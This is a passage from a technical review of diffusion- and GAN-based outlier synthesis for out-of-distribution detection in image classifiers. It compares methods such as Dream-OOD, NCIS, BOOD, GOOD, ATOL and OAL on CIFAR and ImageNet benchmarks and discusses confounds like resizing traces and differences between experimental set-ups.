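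Dream-OOD (Du et al., 2023) uses the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to turn outlying vectors into pictures. It first trains an image encoder to give each photograph an embedding similar to the vector for its class name. It then picks a vector from a region with few embeddings and inserts it into a prompt in place of the class name. The resulting picture may show a distorted horse or nothing recognisable.

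For an image of class $y$ with an embedding $z$ of length one, the encoder's loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\Gamma_y \cdot z/t}}{\sum_j e^{\Gamma_j \cdot z/t}},$$

where $\Gamma_j$ is the vector for the name of class $j$ and $t$ is a temperature. This has the same form as ATOL's alignment loss and a similar weakness. Suppose the vectors are $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "horse" and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ for "truck", with $t = 1$. A horse photograph embedded exactly at the vector for "horse" has a loss of 0.40. At $(1, 0)$, which is 53 degrees away, the loss is only 0.26. Training can therefore push photographs away from the vectors that make Stable Diffusion draw their class.

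Doorenbos and colleagues make this objection in general terms: an embedding that the encoder treats as ID may produce an OOD picture, and the reverse. Their method, NCIS, finds the embeddings with the diffusion model itself. It adds noise $\epsilon$ to a training photograph to get $x_t$, and adjusts a vector $e$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, e)\big\|^2,$$

where $t$ is now the noise level and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise when $e$ stands in the prompt. A low value means that $e$ helps the model to recover this particular photograph. The search starts from the vector for the class name and stops after three updates, which keeps $e$ close to that vector.

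NCIS then trains an invertible network that maps the vectors of each class to a simpler shape, with some coordinates close to zero. NCIS fits a Gaussian to the mapped vectors, samples unlikely points from it and maps them back. The resulting pictures include a leopard-print boot for the class "leopard" and a hamster made of green clay.

The choice of embedding matters more than the shape of the distribution. On CIFAR-100, replacing Dream-OOD's embeddings with the fitted ones cut average FPR95 from 29.5% to 20.2%, while adding the invertible network lowered it by only another 1.6 points. However, the fitting takes a lot of compute, about 13 hours on eight A100 processors for CIFAR-100.

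Liao and colleagues keep Dream-OOD's encoder but look for outliers near the boundaries between known classes. Their method, BOOD, moves each real embedding in small steps that make its correct class less likely, and counts the steps until the predicted class changes. It selects the 5% of embeddings that need the fewest steps, moves them across the boundary and continues for two more steps. An embedding just past the boundary between horses and trucks could produce an image of a truck, which belongs to a known class and so isn't an outlier. Going further than two steps made detection worse, and the images gradually turned into other classes or left the known classes altogether.

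*GOOD* uses an ordinary ID classifier instead of such an encoder. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise in many steps, and *GOOD* uses the classifier to shift the picture at each step. One version of the shift lowers the classifier's negative energy, and another increases the distance between the picture's embedding and those of real images. The prompt still names a known class, so the pictures start close to the ID data. Because the classifier takes the pictures themselves as input, image embeddings don't need to match word vectors.

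### When only the outliers are generated

In all four image methods, every ID example is a photograph and every outlier is generated. As with the earlier GAN methods, a network can therefore learn to separate generated images from photographs instead of known classes from unknown ones.

This false cue can do harm even if a network relies on it only partly. Suppose a detector measures two properties of an image. "Content" averages $+1$ for known classes and $-1$ for unfamiliar ones. "Trace" averages $+3$ for photographs and $-3$ for generated images. Both vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The best score for the training data is content plus three times trace, with an AUROC above 99.99%. When all the test images are real photographs, trace is only noise, and the same score has an AUROC of 67%. Content alone would reach 92%. The detector has learned something useful about content,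 but the heavy weight on trace adds noise that obscures most of it.

The false cue can also make a detector look better than it is. CIFAR images are tiny to begin with, while many of the unfamiliar test images are large photographs that have been shrunk. The generated outliers have also been shrunk, usually from 512 pixels a side to 32. A network that learns to reject images with the marks of shrinking may therefore do very well on this benchmark. In use, familiar and unfamiliar objects would normally come from the same camera and go through the same processing, so those marks would not help the network tell them apart.

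The resizing experiment by Doorenbos and colleagues supports this concern, because the large drops in performance seemed to occur when the outliers and the test images had been resized by different methods. Alternating between methods probably helped by making the traces of any one method a less reliable cue. *GOOD* also did better on CIFAR-100 with a 128-pixel generator than with a 512-pixel one (19.50% against 25.66%), although the two generators differ in more than how much their images are shrunk.

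The gains on larger images are much smaller. NCIS improves on the best earlier result by 29.47 points on CIFAR-100 but by only 4.87 on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. BOOD improves on Dream-OOD by 29.64 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.39 on ImageNet-100. We would expect this pattern if low-level traces left by shrinking images explained much of the progress on CIFAR-100, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

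One result suggests that the false cue does not fully explain what the detector learns. Liao and colleagues also trained a detector on pictures generated from real ID embeddings without moving them, and labelled these pictures as outliers. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 99.61% and AUROC was 7.83%, so real ID images nearly always scored lower than real OOD images. If the network had only learned to recognise generated pictures, its scores for real ID photographs should have stayed high. Apparently it treated the generated pictures and the real ID photographs as similar enough that it applied the outlier label to both.

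A more direct test would be to run a trained detector on both generated pictures and photographs of known classes. If it rejected far more of the generated pictures, it would be relying on the false cue.

### Outliers edited from photographs

Another way to weaken the false cue is to start from a real training image and change only what identifies its class. SONA (2024) does this with a diffusion model, and *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) also makes its outliers from training images. The outlier keeps the style and background of the original. For example, an edited photo of a horse in a field keeps the field and the lighting but no longer shows a proper horse.

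The pair then differs mainly in content, so the network has to learn from content. Such pairs also discourage the network from relying on the background. If nearly all training horses stand on grass, a network can recognise "horse" partly by the grass, but the grass doesn't help it distinguish a horse from an outlier with the same grass and no horse.

Editing can leave its own traces, because a diffusion model usually compresses and rebuilds the whole image, which can alter fine texture even where the content stays the same. Copying the untouched background back from the photograph would remove most of these traces but might leave a visible seam. Compressing and rebuilding the ID images in the same way may be simpler, since both sets would then have the same traces. The edit also has to be strong enough to make the image OOD. A horse with a slightly altered head is still a horse, and using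 it as an outlier would again be mistaken OOD generation.

### Generated images that follow the training set

Dream-ID, a companion to Dream-OOD, generates new images of the known classes to improve a classifier. It uses the same text-aligned embeddings as Dream-OOD but picks vectors close to those of real training images. Because these vectors vary with the training photographs, they can carry over some of the variety in pose, colour and setting, whereas a plain prompt such as "a photo of a horse" gives every image the same starting description.

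This addresses two causes of ID feature mismatch in ATOL, because the labels would describe what the generated images show and the images would follow the training set more closely. Some mismatch would probably remain, because diffusion images still differ from photographs in texture and the encoder's loss allows embeddings to drift from their class vectors. The vectors that NCIS fits to individual photographs would probably be a better starting point.

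Dream-ID and Dream-OOD could together supply a practice task like ATOL's, with in-distribution and outlier data from the same generator. Alignment might still help, as it does in ATOL, but the gap would be smaller.

### Results on CIFAR-100

Doorenbos and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, and *GOOD* all report results for a ResNet-34 network on five sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives FPR95 in per cent. The figures for *GOOD* use the 128-pixel generator.

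| Test images | Dream-OOD | NCIS | BOOD | GOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 58.75 | 14.43 | 5.42 | 6.65 |
| Places365 scenes | 70.85 | 8.72 | 40.55 | 54.92 |
| LSUN scenes | 24.25 | 21.72 | 2.06 | 6.09 |
| iSUN scenes | 1.10 | 1.42 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Textures | 46.60 | 7.90 | 5.10 | 29.79 |
| Average | 40.31 | 10.84 | 10.67 | 19.50 |

NCIS and BOOD have almost the same average, but NCIS is much better on Places365 and BOOD is much better on LSUN. Both datasets consist of scene photographs, so these results are more likely to come from differences in how the outliers and test images were prepared than from the content of the outliers.

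The best ATOL variant, which uses BigGAN, averages 36.72%, but this doesn't show that NCIS is better, because Zheng and colleagues used a WRN-40-2 network and six test sets. The next table shows how much such choices matter. Each row gives average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from one set of experiments, for an ordinary classifier with the energy score, for VOS and NPOS, and for the method the experiments were meant to support. In the last row, that method is OAL, and the figures come from *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (Gao, He and Pu, 2024).

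| Supported method | Network | Test sets | No outliers | VOS | NPOS | Supported method's FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCIS | ResNet-34 | 5 | 80.19 | 73.98 | 46.68 | 10.84 |
| HamOS | ResNet-34 | 5 | 60.86 | 58.55 | 51.41 | 46.68 |
| ATOL with BigGAN | WRN-40-2 | 6 | 71.07 | 75.41 | 62.72 | 36.72 |
| OAL | ResNet-18 | 6 | 55.83 | 60.30 | 91.81 | 51.30 |

NPOS ranges from 46.68% to 91.81%, a wider spread than the gap between NCIS and ATOL. Its AUROC in the last row is 52.19%, close to chance, so something probably went wrong in that run. VOS improves detection in two sets of experiments and harms it in the other two. Even the classifiers without outliers differ by 24 points, so the improvement within a row is more informative than a comparison between rows.

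*GOOD* has a similar problem. Its classifier without generated outliers starts at 48.31% on CIFAR-100, but the Dream-OOD figure beside it comes from experiments in which the energy score alone gives 80.19%. The method also uses a new score that combines energy with the distance to real embeddings. It weights the two by comparing the distances of the whole test set with those of known ID images. An ordinary detector judges one image at a time, so it doesn't have the distances for the whole test set.

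On ImageNet-100, this new score accounts for a large part of the gain. Training on the generated outliers and using the energy score alone lowers FPR95 from 48.68% to 30.82%, and the combined score lowers it further to 17.70%. The 30.82% is the fairer figure to compare with 33.89% for NCIS, 35.37% for BOOD and 38.76% for Dream-OOD. The outliers from GOOD may still be the best of the four, but on that comparison they lead NCIS by about three points, rather than the sixteen obtained with the combined score.

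The diffusion methods have another advantage over VOS, HamOS, GCOS and ATOL's CIFAR experiments. Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge collection of web images, which very likely included scenes and textures like those in the tests. The detector is not trained on those images directly, but the generated outliers can reflect some of what Stable Diffusion learned from them. It is therefore misleading to describe the whole system as trained on ID data alone, even though the real photographs used to train the classifier are all ID.

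### A rerun of ATOL

Gao and colleagues ran ATOL's published code on CIFAR-100. The table compares the FPR95 they obtained with the original DCGAN results, which appear in two slightly different versions, and with the original results for plain MaxLogit.

| Test images | MaxLogit | ATOL, original results | ATOL, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 84.40 | 70.85 and 75.50 | 77.20 |
| Textures | 79.05 | 63.10 and 64.90 | 62.80 |
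| Places365 scenes | 79.25 | 75.30 and 70.55 | 75.65 |
| Average of the three | 80.90 | 69.75 and 70.32 | 71.88 |

Other people reran the code and got nearly the same numbers as the original. But these three test sets are among the ones on which ATOL helps least. Its average improvement over MaxLogit in the rerun was about nine points. The rerun doesn't include the resized LSUN and iSUN scenes, where the original improvements were more than 20 points, or test the BigGAN version or training without alignment.

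Gao and colleagues also compare ATOL with OAL, which averages 51.39% on the same three sets. OAL takes outlier vectors from Stable Diffusion before they become images, and trains the network to make ID features independent of them. The comparison mostly reflects different set-ups. OAL enlarges the CIFAR images to 224 pixels a side, and its network trained without outliers already averages 56.40% on these sets with the energy score, far better than ATOL's 71.88%.

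OAL's synthetic outliers contribute little. The method also trains the small network to imitate a larger one that already classifies the known classes well. With imitation alone, average FPR95 over all six test sets is 51.45%. Adding the outliers lowers it only to 51.30%, averaged over three runs. Using the outliers without imitation gives 55.93%, almost exactly the same as ordinary training.

### ATOL against real outliers

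Outlier exposure with real images is a useful baseline for any synthetic method. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, it has an average FPR95 of 10.76% on CIFAR-10 and 39.49% on CIFAR-100. ATOL with DCGAN does worse, at 14.31% and 55.52%, and ATOL with BigGAN does slightly better, at 8.61% and 36.72%.

The averages hide a trade-off between the two kinds of outliers. On CIFAR-100, BigGAN's outliers work better than real ones for house numbers, textures and the two sets of resized scenes. Real outliers work much better for Places365 (43.25% against 66.90%) and cropped LSUN scenes (24.95% against 43.95%). The detector evidently still learns something about ordinary scenes from a varied collection of real photographs that it doesn't learn from BigGAN's images.

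On ImageNet, where outlier exposure hardly helps, ATOL does far better, with an FPR95 of 51.80% against 73.80% for outlier exposure. ATOL's improvement over MaxLogit is uneven across test sets. Textures accounts for 63% of it, with FPR95 falling from 63.42% to 13.85%. On the nature photographs of iNaturalist, ATOL is slightly worse than MaxLogit, at 60.98% against 57.41%.

### Similar unknown classes

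Most of these tests use unfamiliar images that look nothing like the known classes. Zheng and colleagues also ran a harder test, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. Both contain small photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects in much the same style. ATOL's FPR95 was 42.80%, about three times its usual average but still lower than the 45.64% of the best of the three other detectors they tried. On LSUN-Fix, a version of the LSUN scenes closer in style to CIFAR-10, ATOL's FPR95 was 22.25%, compared with 5.20% on the usual resized LSUN scenes. Much of ATOL's success on the resized scenes may therefore depend on differences in style.

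Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with OAL. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, their method cut FPR95 from 19.68% to 5.67% on handwritten digits, but only from 34.40% to 31.22% on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown, OAL's FPR95 was 61.24%, no better than the 60.84% of the energy score without outliers.

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* focuses on similar images and includes several of the newer methods. Two of its four tests involve unknown classes in the sense used here: dog breeds missing from training, and retinal photographs of diseases other than the known one. The other two use digits in unfamiliar colours and damaged examples of known objects. The table gives results for a WRN-40-2, in per cent.

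| Method | Dogs AUROC | Dogs FPR95 | Retina AUROC | Retina FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, energy score | 88.35 | 80.00 | 69.74 | 81.50 |
| VOS | 99.25 | 5.00 | 70.52 | 80.00 |
| Dream-OOD | 79.00 | 80.00 | 73.35 | 89.00 |
| NCIS | 99.35 | 10.00 | 75.29 | 85.50 |
| GCOS | 99.55 | 0.00 | 79.23 | 73.00 |

The dog results are almost perfect for three methods but may be unreliable. Every FPR95 in that column is a multiple of 5%, which would happen if the test used only 20 unfamiliar images. GCOS and NCIS would then differ by two images. MaxLogit's AUROC on dogs is also only 58.42%, 30 points below the energy score's, although the two scores are usually very close. The figures for MaxLogit and the other classical scores may therefore come from a different network or test set.

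On the retinal photographs, even GCOS accepts 73% of the images of unfamiliar diseases as ID. Dream-OOD and NCIS have a higher AUROC than training without outliers but a worse FPR95, so they make the lowest-scoring ID images harder to separate from the unfamiliar diseases. Doorenbos and colleagues acknowledge that Stable Diffusion limits how realistic their outliers can be in fields such as medical imaging. VOS and GCOS avoid this limitation because they don't generate images, but they still need the feature extractor to embed an unfamiliar disease differently from the known one.
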